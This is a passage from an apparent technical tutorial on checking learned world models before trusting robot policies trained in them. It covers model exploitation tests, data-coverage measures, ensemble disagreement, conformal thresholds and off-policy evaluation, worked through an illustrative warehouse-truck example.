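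*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the world model unchanged and reduces the reward for generated video that is likely to be wrong. The researchers generated clips from recorded actions, compared them with the real footage that followed, and trained a network to predict the mismatch without seeing that footage. During policy training in the world model, the reward for a clip with predicted mismatch H is multiplied by 1 − αH, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

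On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the policy trained this way succeeded 63.7% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the initial policy and 60.9% for a version of Jiang and colleagues' method without the refit. Relative to the version without the refit, success rose from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group but fell from 64.0% to 61.6% on another. A stronger penalty raised success on the second group to 66.2%, but the researchers had to run tests in LIBERO to discover that. On a physical robot, the new policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the initial policy in 27 of 40, a difference that could be due to chance.

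People labelled 50 generated clips as hallucinated or sound. Given one clip of each kind, the mismatch network scored the hallucinated one as more suspect about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Inspectors who look for blurred or distorted frames could therefore miss hallucinated clips. The mismatch network is also a learned model, so a policy that trains against it for long enough may find hallucinated clips that it scores as sound.

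### Running the search as a test

Engineers can use the same kind of search to test a model before they rely on it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, include this in a proposed benchmark. The tester searches for policies with the highest predicted value, runs a safe subset of them in reality or in a trusted simulator, and reports how often they fail and how large the gap is:

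gap = J_M(π̂) − J_P(π̂),

where π̂ is the policy that the optimiser produced in the model. Yu and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than a correct ranking of a fixed set of policies, because an optimiser can lead a policy into states that none of the fixed policies visited.

The warehouse engineers first need to choose what the search should maximise. One sensible choice is speed, with the predicted tipping risk kept below 0.2% per loaded corner, because a policy that seems both very fast and very safe probably relies on an error in the model. They should repeat the search from different starting points and with different algorithms, and give it access to the model's internal variables, since that made the tricks easier to find in Ha and Schmidhuber's game.

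Next, the engineers choose which of the resulting policies to run. A random sample gives an estimate of the typical gap. Policies that look physically odd are more likely to reveal a large gap, but the engineers should report those results separately, because they are weak evidence of the average gap.

Before the real trials, the engineers should predict each chosen policy's risk again with fresh simulated runs. These policies were selected partly because they were lucky in the search's runs, and without this step the engineers would mistake the effect of that luck for an error in the model. Suppose the fresh runs predict that one policy will tip the truck in 0.2% of loaded corners. The engineers fit the truck with outriggers and test it on a closed floor, where it tips onto the outriggers 6 times in 200 loaded corners. The observed rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1%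 to 6.4%. The prediction falls below this interval, so the model is wrong about these corners, and the engineers know which states to examine.

Some policies will be too dangerous to try even on a closed floor. A trusted simulator can replace the real trial, but it exposes only the errors it doesn't share with the model. If both leave out loads that shift on the pallet, their predictions will be wrong in the same way. A policy that nobody can test should count as unresolved rather than passed.

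The engineers then repair the model and search again. The simplest repair is to refit it with the new runs included, as Jiang and colleagues did. The refitted model will have its own errors, so the search has to start afresh, although the old exploits are worth keeping to check that they no longer work. Each round also needs new real runs, because the runs used to refit the model can't test it independently.

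### Repair without new runs

Real runs are expensive, and some are too dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using human judgement instead. A person who can't say how a truck should take a corner can still see that it shouldn't pass through a shelf. In this method, a person compares two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one. The wording of the question matters, because someone asked which run does the task better may prefer the shortcut through the shelf.

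The method then uses the model's probabilities to predict which transition the person will pick. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a transition that passes through the shelf and 0.1 to one that stops in front of it, the predicted chance that the person picks the stop is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third. When the person does pick the stop, training makes it more likely relative to passing through the shelf. To avoid wasting questions, the method trains several copies of the model and asks mostly about states where the copies disagree.

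In 10 by 10 grid mazes, 1,600 answers to targeted questions raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about evenly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, targeted questions improved the model, while evenly chosen ones made it worse. Answers are a poor substitute for data when there is no model to start from, since learning from scratch took around a million answers to match roughly a thousand observed transitions.

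In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules gave the answers instead of people, and the environments were small. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement between the copies, and they acknowledge having no guarantee against exploitation. For the warehouse, the method might remove trucks that drive through shelves. It is much less suited to distinguishing a 1% chance of tipping from a 5% chance, because tipping and staying upright both look realistic and the error is in how often each happens.

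### When the search finds nothing

An exploit that works in the model but fails in reality proves that the model is wrong in particular states. A search that finds no exploits is weaker evidence that the model is accurate, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the engineers looked.

Suppose testers draw 60 policies at random from those that the search produced, test each one well enough to detect a gap of a given size, and find none. They can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the policies from that search have such a gap. This result applies only to that search's objective, algorithm and computing budget. A longer search might reach policies that this one did not. If the model is within the scope of the exploitability theorem, reversed pairs exist even when the test finds no gap, so they must be small, hard for this optimiser to find, or missing from the sample.

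The 5% figure applies to a target policy only if the engineers draw that policy at random from the same search. If they deploy the policy with the best predicted score, they have selected again, so the optimiser's curse applies again.

If the company wants to verify one fixed policy, it can use a model that other policies could exploit, because errors in states the fixed policy never reaches don't affect its proof. But if the company plans to optimise a new policy in the same model every month, any exploit could become next month's policy. For the fixed policy, the search finds states where the model fails, and the engineers still have to check whether the truck will reach them.

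## Comparing where the policy goes with where the data are

The engineers can start checking which states the target policy will reach by running it in the model, without driving a truck. They list the state-action pairs it visits and count the logged transitions near each pair. Suppose they simulate 10,000 runs of five manoeuvres each. Of the 50,000 pairs, 34,000 are slow driving (region A), 15,000 are fast, loaded corners (region B) and 1,000 are fast driving on the wet ramp (region C). The logs contain only 100 transitions for B and none for C.

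Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this mismatch the action-coverage gap. They want developers to declare the conditions in which a world model's verdicts are valid, and to detect and reject cases outside those conditions. They note that no protocol yet exists for doing this across different kinds of robot.

### What a wrong model does to the list

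The list of states the policy will reach comes from the model under test, so comparing it with the data is circular. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data never showed the car entering a certain forbidden zone. When the researchers used the model to imagine driving into the zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. A list built from that rollout would include the safe spot, which has plenty of data around it, and would miss what really happens inside the zone.

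A listed pair with no data near it still leaves a gap in the safety argument, even if the real truck never reaches that pair, because the model's predicted risk depends on an untested prediction. The real truck may also reach pairs that aren't on the list, and how likely this is depends on the model's errors earlier in the run.

The side-by-side runs that Ahmed and Khalil used for their bound make this precise. Let U be the set of pairs without data. A real run can reach U only if the matching simulated run also reaches it, or if the two runs separate earlier, at a pair outside U. Therefore

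P(real run reaches U) ≤ P(simulated run reaches U) + Σ E[e(sₜ,aₜ); U not yet reached],

where the sum covers the steps of the run and counts errors only at pairs outside U. All those pairs have some data near them, so the engineers can hope to estimate the errors.

At most 10% of the simulated runs reach the wet ramp, U, because the ramp takes up 2% of the steps and each run has five steps. The errors in regions A and B add 5 × 0.127, or about 0.63, so the real chance of the truck using the ramp could be as high as 0.73. If a better model reduced the error at fast corners from 0.4 to 0.01, this limit would fall to 0.15. To show that the truck mostly stays off the ramp, the engineers have to improve the model at the corners.

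### Counts, distances and densities

In a model with a limited number of states and actions, the engineers can count how often each state-action pair appears in the logs. If the model is a table of observed frequencies, the count also limits its expected error. With n independent records of a pair and k possible outcomes, the expected one-step error is at most ½√((k−1)/n), which is 0.09 for 100 records and four outcomes. A neural network may learn much less about a region than the records there would allow. The warehouse model is a neural network trained mostly on slow driving, and its error in region B is 0.4 despite the 100 records there.

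The 100 records in region B might also all come from half-loaded trucks, while the new policy corners with full loads. A count would miss this, but measuring the distance from each pair on the list to the nearest logged pairs would reveal it. To measure distance, the engineers have to decide how a difference of one metre compares with a difference of 100 kilograms. They can then set a threshold by measuring how far each driver's records lie from the nearest records of the other drivers. A simulated pair is outside the data if its distance is greater than 99% of these distances. Using the tenth-nearest record instead of the nearest prevents a single stray record from counting as coverage.

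Distances between camera images are less reliable, because two pictures of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel. Engineers usually measure distance in a neural network's internal representation instead. But a network can give very different inputs nearly the same representation, a fault called feature collapse, so the measured distance between a wet ramp and a dry one might be close to zero.

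A density model estimates how common pairs like a given state and action are in the logs, and the engineers can flag pairs with a low estimate. Seo and colleagues tested this on the simulated car with data from 1,000 safe drives. They built the flags into a safety filter, which overrides an action when it predicts danger. The filter detected 56% of the unsafe states when the density model covered only predicted states, and 87% when it covered states and actions together. A model of predicted states alone can miss a jump like the one into the safe spot, because the predicted state resembles states in the logs and only the state and action that led to it are unusual.

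### A classifier and the density ratio

The engineers can also train a classifier to tell logged pairs from rollout pairs. They give it equal numbers of both, and it outputs the probability c(s,a) that a pair came from a rollout. If r is how common the pair is in the rollouts and d is how common it is in the logs, an ideal classifier outputs c = r/(r+d). Rearranging gives the density ratio:

r/d = c/(1−c).

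In region A, c is about 0.405 and the ratio is 0.68, so the policy drives slowly somewhat less often than the drivers did. In region B, c is 0.9967 and the ratio is 300. In region C, c is 1 and the ratio is infinite. These ratios can later serve as importance weights for the old records.

The classifier's overall accuracy is a poor measure of coverage. Even an ideal classifier would be right only 66% of the time here, because most of the new policy's driving is slow, like most of the driving in the data. One in 50 of the new policy's steps has no data at all, yet an engineer might conclude from the low accuracy that the two sets are similar.

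Large ratios are hard to estimate. If the classifier outputs 0.99 in region B instead of 0.9967, the ratio falls from 300 to 99, and if it outputs 0.999, the ratio rises to 999. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such ratios across the sciences, describes a "density chasm" in which the two distributions are so far apart that classifiers have almost no informative examples. It treats a complete lack of overlap as a separate problem, because the ratio then doesn't exist and more data from the same source won't change that.

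With a video model, the classifier may also learn to recognise generated frames by their blur and then label every rollout unfamiliar. Engineers can avoid this by replaying logged actions through the model and using the resulting frames in place of the original recordings.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Counts, distances and ratios describe the data without testing the model's predictions. For a score that does depend on the predictions, engineers often train an ensemble of several models on the same data from different random starting points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the disagreement of M models as

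u(s,a) = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ(s,a) − μ(s,a)‖²,

where fₘ is the prediction of model m and μ is the average prediction. Suppose five models predict that a truck will drift 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimetres in a slow turn. The square root of u is then 0.6 centimetres. For a fast turn they predict 5, 15, 25, 40 and 90 centimetres, and the square root of u is about 30. The slow turns in the logs force the models towards the same answer, while the few fast turns leave them free to differ.

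Several studies have compared such scores with the model's true error. In an early one, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first tested each ensemble on data from policies other than the one that produced its training data. They then trained policies in the model with no penalty for uncertainty, picked the policies whose results the model overestimated most, and replayed their rollouts in the true simulator. Their score took into account both how much the models in the ensemble disagreed and how much noise each model estimated.

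In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five versions of an image-based model of a simulated cheetah on behaviour like a trained policy's and on random behaviour. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a released model of a four-legged robot. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the score puts the predictions in the same order as their true errors and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

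| Study | Where the researchers tested the score | Rank correlation with error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | HalfCheetah, data from other policies | 0.82 |
| Lu and colleagues | HalfCheetah, policies that exploit the model | 0.61 |
| Lu and colleagues | Hopper, data from other policies | 0.79 |
| Lu and colleagues | Hopper, policies that exploit the model | 0.79 |
| Vakalis | Cheetah, near the trained policy's behaviour | 0.68 |
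| Vakalis | Cheetah, random behaviour | 0.03 |
| Singh | Four-legged robot, up to 100 steps ahead | 0.90 |

The highest figure comes from the easiest test, since Singh's data cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the model may have trained on the same recordings. The results of Lu and colleagues for HalfCheetah are closer to the warehouse's problem, and there the correlation fell once the policies had exploited the model. Vakalis's result for random behaviour is worse still, because the score contained almost no information about the error. (Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report correlations of about 0.80 in size for three scores that need no ensemble, but on unseen sequences from the training tasks.)

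Disagreement still did better than distance from the data. In Vakalis's tests on two other families of models, disagreement correlated with error at 0.78 and 0.42, and distance at 0.52 and 0.14. Averaging the two with a fixed formula had helped slightly on the first family, but it made the ranking slightly worse on both of the others. In the car experiment by Seo and colleagues, a filter based on ensemble disagreement recognised 95% of the unsafe states, more than a filter based on either density model did.

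A model can be accurate far from its data. Lu and colleagues found that their score identified the steps with the largest errors better than it identified the steps farthest from the data. A policy that reaches states far from the data is therefore not always exploiting an error, but engineers need evidence that the model is accurate there before they can rely on it in a proof.

Even when ensemble disagreement ranks errors well, it doesn't give their size. Singh checked how often the truth fell within one standard deviation of the ensemble's average prediction, which should happen 68% of the time if the errors are normally distributed and the spread is right. It happened 16% of the time one step ahead and 4.6% of the time over 100 steps. The 100-step figure was low partly because the released program fed the average prediction back to all the models at every step, so their differences couldn't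 build up. When each model continued from its own predictions, that figure rose to 33%. The engineers can use disagreement to decide which corners to inspect first, but they can't substitute it for e(s,a) in the safety bound.

### How the models can agree and all be wrong

Ensemble members learn from the same logs, so anything missing from the logs is missing from all of them. For example, if the drivers sped up only in empty aisles, all five models can wrongly predict that speeding is safe. More logs of the same kind would make them agree even more closely. The models also share errors if they all have the wrong form, for example if none of them can represent a load shifting on its pallet. They disagree only where the data and their shared design leave room for different predictions.

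Engineers often make the models even more alike to save computing time. The five models in the ensemble that Singh tested shared one large network and had only small separate output parts, so they had 89% of their parameters in common. Five fully separate models gave a more realistic spread, but it was still too small.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a failure that also affects the list of visits. They studied a common type of world model that predicts in a compressed representation of camera images. On four simulated control tasks, they started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of rollouts from familiar states, even as the error in the predicted body positions grew. The rollouts seemed to drift back to familiar parts of the representation, although the researchers describe their plots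 of this drift as observations, not definitive findings. The models also overestimated the reward.

A list made from such rollouts would show good coverage and low disagreement at the late steps, where the model is badly wrong. Short rollouts from many logged states leave less time for this drift. In the same experiments, rollouts from familiar states stayed accurate when a real observation corrected the model's internal state before each prediction. But short rollouts mostly stay near the logged states they start from, so the engineers also need the long ones.

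The engineers can also test the score on their own data by refitting the ensemble without the fastest driver's records and checking whether disagreement rises with error on those records. In *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested world models on held-out demonstrators in a similar way. Better predictions for those demonstrators did not correlate well with the success of policies trained in the models. A score that fails on the fastest driver is probably useless for the new policy, but one that passes may still fail at speeds no driver reached.

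### Setting a threshold by conformal prediction

To use disagreement as a detector, the engineers need a threshold above which they treat a pair as unfamiliar. They can set one by conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes few assumptions about how the data are distributed. They set aside 99 logged runs that they did not use for fitting and give each run one score, such as the disagreement level that only 5% of its steps exceed. They take the 95th smallest score as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

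The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new runs wouldn't change the probability of the data. Seo and colleagues score whole runs because the steps within a run depend on each other. They state that their guarantee covers only data like the training data. It therefore limits how often the detector raises false alarms on familiar runs, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also sets its threshold from familiar states alone, so its guarantee has the same limitation.

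Conformal prediction can also bound the error itself. If the engineers use the gap between the predicted and recorded outcomes as the score, the model's error on a new run will stay within the threshold with 95% probability. This is much closer to what a safety case needs, but it requires the new run to be exchangeable with the logged ones, and a new policy gives good reason to doubt that. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that changing the control policy can shift the distribution of future scores and invalidate the guarantee.

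The guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, includes a theorem of this kind. In the warehouse example, if the five manoeuvres in a run are independent, 99.5% of logged runs consist entirely of slow driving, compared with only 14.5% of the new policy's runs. The distance is 0.85, so the 95% guarantee falls to 10%.

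Weighting the calibration runs by their density ratios can restore the guarantee, as *PERRY* (2025) describes for estimating how a new policy will perform. But the weights have to be right, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these methods have been held back because such ratios are hard to evaluate in high dimensions. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show how to use new inputs, without knowing their outcomes, to estimate how much coverage is lost. Before deployment, the engineers can get such inputs for the new policy only from the model's rollouts, so the estimate again depends on the model they are trying to check.

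Recalibration is difficult even without a new policy. Singh rescaled the robot ensemble's spread separately for each forecast length, using nine recordings to set the scale and a tenth recording to test it. The one-standard-deviation range then contained about the right share of outcomes, but the two-standard-deviation range contained 84% over 100 steps instead of 95%. This was because very large errors, the ones that matter most in a safety case, were too common.

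### Sorting the policy's visits

The engineers can now sort the listed regions into covered, thin and absent. To be 95% confident that an outcome's true rate is below 0.2%, they need about 1,500 independent records in which it never happens. They therefore call a region covered if it has at least 1,500 records from several drivers, thin if it has fewer, and absent if it has none. The disagreement levels below are invented, like the other warehouse figures.

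| Region | Visits in 50,000 simulated steps | Logged transitions | Density ratio | Ensemble disagreement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: slow driving | 34,000 | 99,900 | 0.68 | low | covered |
| B: fast, loaded cornering | 15,000 | 100 | 300 | high | thin |
| C: fast driving on the wet ramp | 1,000 | 0 | infinite | low | absent |

Disagreement is low in region C because all the models extend what they learned on dry floors to the wet ramp. The engineers should therefore lower a region's rating when disagreement is high, but never raise it because disagreement is low. The visit numbers come from the model and may be wrong for the real truck, especially after a fast corner.

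Even in region A, the engineers have to measure the model's error. In region B, they have 100 real outcomes to measure it with, and each has to represent 150 of the policy's simulated visits.

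## Estimating the model's error on the new policy from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a target policy would do from data that another policy produced. Its basic idea is to let one record represent many visits. The engineers give each record an importance weight, the ratio of how often the new policy visits that state-action pair to how often the drivers did, then average the weighted records.

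They can use this to estimate from the logs, without the world model, how often the new policy would tip a truck, and compare the result with the model's estimate. They can also use it to weight the model's prediction errors on the logs, which gives the model's average error under the new policy, the number used in the safety bound.

### Weighting whole runs

Trajectory importance sampling gives a weight to each logged run. The weight is the run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the drivers. Both probabilities contain the same starting-state and dynamics terms, which cancel, leaving

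w = ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ),

where π_b is the behaviour policy. The engineers therefore don't need to know the real dynamics. If yᵢ is 1 when run i ended in harm and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of harm from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ yᵢ.

This is right on average as long as the drivers had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

The weights can become enormous. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the drivers choose the faster option half the time and the new policy always chooses it. A run that takes the faster option at every step has a ratio of 2 at each one, so its weight is 2²⁰, about a million. Every other run has a weight of zero. With 20,000 logged runs, there is a 98% chance that the logs contain no such run, and the estimated probability of harm is then exactly zero, whatever the true risk. If the logs contain one such run and it ended in harm,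 the estimate is about 52, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

Making the policies more alike only delays the problem. If the new policy chooses the faster option 60% of the time, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. It is 2.2 after 20 steps and about 17 billion after 600, which is one minute of driving. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) takes its title from this exponential growth.

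Per-step weights help somewhat. If an accident happens at step 3, the engineers multiply only the ratios up to step 3, because the driver's later actions can't have caused it:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢ,₀:ₜ cᵢ,ₜ,

where cᵢ,ₜ is 1 if run i first came to harm at step t, and wᵢ,₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios up to that step. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n also makes the estimate steadier, at the price of a bias that shrinks as the data grow. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers regard the combination of both changes as the most practical estimator of this family. Its variance can still grow exponentially with the length of the run.

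All these weights require the probability of each logged action. A software controller can record its own probabilities, but engineers have to estimate them for human drivers. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and obtained more accurate per-step estimates than an earlier benchmark that used estimated probabilities.

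### Weighting visits instead of runs

Liu and colleagues avoid the long product by weighting each visit to a state separately. In their example, the states form a circle. The old policy usually moves clockwise, and the new one moves anticlockwise with that same probability. Long runs of the two policies hardly ever match, so the trajectory weights can become huge. But both policies visit every state equally often, so the weight for each record is just the probability ratio for its action.

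The general weight is the visitation ratio

w(s,a) = d_π(s,a) / d_D(s,a),

where d_π is the new policy's visitation distribution in the real world and d_D is the distribution of the logged pairs. The average of w(s,a) × cost over the logs is then the new policy's average cost per step.

Since nobody has run the new policy, d_π is unknown. Liu and colleagues find the ratio by using the fact that, over a long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. Let w(s) be the ratio for states alone. This balance condition then requires the average of w(s) π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over the logged transitions that end in s′ to equal w(s′). Liu and colleagues search for a function w that meets this requirement.

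Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, remove the need to know the drivers' action probabilities, so the logs can mix many drivers with different habits. They start from a simple fact. The function x(s,a) that minimises

½ E_D[x²] − E_π[x]

is the visitation ratio, because at each pair the expression is ½ d_D x² − d_π x, which is smallest at x = d_π/d_D. The first average is over the logs, but the second is over the new policy's unknown visits. To remove it, they define a new function ν that adds up x along the new policy's future path, with later steps discounted by γ. The second average then becomes (1−γ) times the average of ν over starting states, which the engineers do have. They need only logged transitions, starting states and the new policy's choice of action in each state.

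The method assumes that the ratio has a finite upper limit, so it can't be used for the wet ramp. Weighting single visits also requires the state to include everything that affects what happens next. If earlier turns have loosened the load and the state doesn't record this, two visits that look the same can have very different risks.

### Weighting the model's errors

The safety bound adds up the model's one-step errors over its own rollouts, so for this purpose the engineers don't need the real visitation ratio. They can use the ratio of simulated to logged visits, which they have already computed: 0.68 for slow driving (region A), 300 for fast, loaded corners (region B) and infinity for the wet ramp (region C). The estimate is

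average error = (1/n) Σ w(sᵢ,aᵢ) e(sᵢ,aᵢ).

This gives the same 0.127 as before. The ramp has no records, so the engineers have to add its share of up to 0.02 by hand.

A single record is not enough to calculate the one-step error e(s,a), because the error compares two probability distributions and a record contains only one next state. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2023) notes that this usually makes an exact calculation impossible.

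One way around this is to group similar records, as the three regions do. If the outcome frequencies in the 100 logged fast corners exactly match the true probabilities, the measured error in region B equals the true error of 0.4. Small groups exaggerate the error on average, because even a perfect model's probabilities won't match the frequencies in a small sample.

Another way is to compare averages of a single quantity, for which one outcome per record is enough. Let h(s′) be the model's own prediction of the probability that a run now in s′ ends in harm. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, derive an exact equation for discounted rewards. For harm within T steps, with the step number counted as part of the state, it becomes

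p_M − p_P = T × E_D[ w(s,a) (E_M[h] − h(s′)) ],

where E_M[h] is the average of h over the next states that the model predicts, s′ is the next state in the record, and w is the real visitation ratio. As in the exact equation from *MOPO*, errors keep their signs.

Suppose only tipping counts as harm, the model predicts it correctly in slow driving, and real trucks visit the regions as often as simulated ones. In region B, the model predicts a 1% risk of tipping, but the recorded rate is 5%. Over a run of five manoeuvres, the model understates the probability of harm by about 5 × 0.30 × 0.04, or six percentage points. In a bad case, an error on the ramp could change this estimate by up to ten points.

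These calculations are trustworthy only if the records played no part in fitting the model or choosing the policy. The engineers could split the logs into ten parts and score each part with a model fitted to the other nine, but the search for the new policy may still have used a model fitted to all ten. They therefore need to test on logs they set aside before the search. The calculations here use all 100 fast corners as if they came from such logs. If the engineers had set aside only a tenth of the logs, they would have about ten fast corners to test on.

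### The effective sample size

When a few records have very large weights, the estimate depends mostly on those few. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It equals the number of records when all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains. In the warehouse, 99,900 records have a weight of about 0.68 and 100 have a weight of 300. The weights add up to 98,000 and their squares to about 9.05 million, so

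n_eff = 98,000² / 9,050,000 ≈ 1,060.

The 100,000 transitions are worth about as much as 1,060 from the new policy itself.

Even this figure overstates the precision of the estimated tipping risk, because the formula uses only the weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that leaving out the quantity being estimated can introduce a substantial error. If trucks tip only in region B, the estimated tipping rate per manoeuvre depends on the 100 records there and is about as precise as one from 350 manoeuvres driven by the new policy.

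The effective sample size also can't reveal missing data. If someone deleted the 100 fast corners from the logs, the remaining weights would all be equal and the effective sample size would rise to 99,900, although the logs would cover only 68% of the new policy's driving. The average weight, which should be close to 1, is a better warning. In the original logs it is 0.98, because there are no records of the ramp, which accounts for 2% of the new policy's visits. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate steadier but hides this shortfall.

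### Confidence limits

A safety case needs an upper bound on the risk, and the estimate alone doesn't provide one. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for computing a lower confidence bound on a new policy's return from old trajectories. If harm counts as negative return, this gives an upper bound on harm.

Such bounds tend to be wide because they have to allow for the largest weights. Jiang and Li give a simple version based on Hoeffding's inequality. If each term in the average lies in a range of width b, the average of n independent terms is within

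b √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the truth with probability at least 1−δ. For the tipping rate, b is 300, because one tipped truck in region B counts 300 times. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.29. The rate itself can't exceed 1, so this says nothing.

Thomas and colleagues' bound is better suited to such weights, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that it still needs too much data for fields such as robotics. That paper instead uses the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, recomputes the estimate each time, and uses the spread of the results as an approximate interval. This can fail badly when the important event is missing from the logs. In the 20-step example, if no logged run is fast throughout, every resample gives zero and the interval has no width.

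The engineers can get a much better estimate for the warehouse by treating the regions separately. Five tipped trucks in 100 independent corners give a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3% for region B. Since B accounts for 30% of the new policy's manoeuvres, it contributes between 0.5 and 3.4 percentage points to the tipping rate, and the ramp could add another two. This assumes that the corners in region B are alike. If the drivers took only the gentle ones fast, the interval is too low.

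It also relies on correct weights. If a classifier put the ratio in region B at 99 instead of 300, the model's estimated average error would be 0.046 instead of 0.127, and the five-step bound would fall from 0.63 to 0.23 before adding anything for the ramp. The ordinary interval around the estimate wouldn't account for this mistake.

*Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the effect on a toy problem with three states. Shi and colleagues added random errors to the true visitation ratios and the true future rewards, then computed 90% intervals in 200 repetitions. The intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time when the added errors shrank quickly with the amount of data, but not when they shrank slowly. Errors are likely to shrink slowly when the state has many dimensions, and Shi and colleagues consider the visitation ratio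 even harder to learn than future rewards. Their own method adds further corrections, and its intervals remained reliable in the same test.

### Using the world model as a baseline

The doubly robust estimator starts from the world model's answer and uses the logs to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. For a logged run, the engineers work backwards from the last step with

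V(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ cₜ + V(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) ].

Here Q̂(s,a) is the model's prediction of the total cost from action a onwards, V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions, cₜ is the recorded cost, and ρₜ is the single-step ratio π/π_b. If the prediction matches what happened, the bracket is zero and the model's estimate is unchanged. Otherwise, the estimate changes by the weighted difference.

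The same idea works with weights for single visits. Suppose the model predicts a 1% chance of tipping in region B and none elsewhere, so its average prediction under the new policy is 0.3% per manoeuvre. The recorded rate in region B is 5%, so the correction is 0.30 × (5% − 1%), or 1.2 points, and the estimate is 1.5%. The model's prediction of zero on the ramp remains uncorrected because there are no records there. The final figure doesn't show that 2% of the manoeuvres depend on the model alone.

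The engineers may have to estimate both the weights and the predictions. The estimator is called doubly robust because its result still approaches the truth with more data as long as either is correct. It also usually varies less than importance sampling, because the large weights multiply only the model's errors instead of the whole outcome.

The gain is smaller for rare accidents. Jiang and Li show that the variance can remain large even with perfect predictions if the outcomes are random. When a model correctly predicts a 5% chance of tipping, its prediction still differs from the outcome by 95 percentage points each time a truck tips. The baseline would help much more in estimating a truck's drift in centimetres, if the model predicts most of the drift correctly.

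### Fitting a model to the new policy's states

So far the engineers have used weights to judge a finished model, but they could also use them to fit a better one. Ordinary fitting chooses the model that makes the logged transitions most likely, so slow driving has the most influence on the fit. *Minimax Model Learning* instead proposes choosing a model whose weighted errors stay small in the states that matter for the new policy.

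Since the correct weights and risk predictions are unknown, the engineers choose a set W of possible weight functions and a set H of possible functions for the future risk. For each candidate model M, they find the pair that makes the weighted error largest, and then choose the model for which this worst case is smallest:

min over M of max over w in W and h in H of | E_D[ w(s,a) (E_M[h] − h(s′)) ] |.

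If the sets contain the right functions, this worst case also limits how far the policy's value in the chosen model can be from its real value. The engineers can check part of that condition by running the policy in the model, but they must assume the part that involves the real world.

Voloshin and colleagues report that, in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, their method estimated the policy's value with nearly ten times less error than ordinary fitting did. Importance sampling did much worse than either, whether it weighted whole runs or individual steps.

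Another experiment by Voloshin and colleagues shows why a model can estimate a policy's value well and still describe the dynamics badly. The real system was noisy, but all the candidate models were noise-free, including one with exactly the right average motion. As the set of candidates grew, the method chose a different model, because a slightly wrong motion could make up for the missing noise and give a better estimate of the policy's value. They note that a policy optimised in the chosen model would have been worse in the real system.

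In the warehouse, a model fitted for one truck policy therefore needs a new check before anyone uses it for another. Dong and colleagues also found that if no candidate model is accurate everywhere, guarding against every weight function in a large set makes the method too cautious. They choose the policy and the model together, so the model only has to be accurate in the states that policy reaches.

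### Which estimators work in practice

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight environments, including small graphs, grid mazes and an Atari driving game. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value. No estimator was consistently best. The table lists some of the estimators they recommend, with the share of tests in which each came within 10% of the best result.

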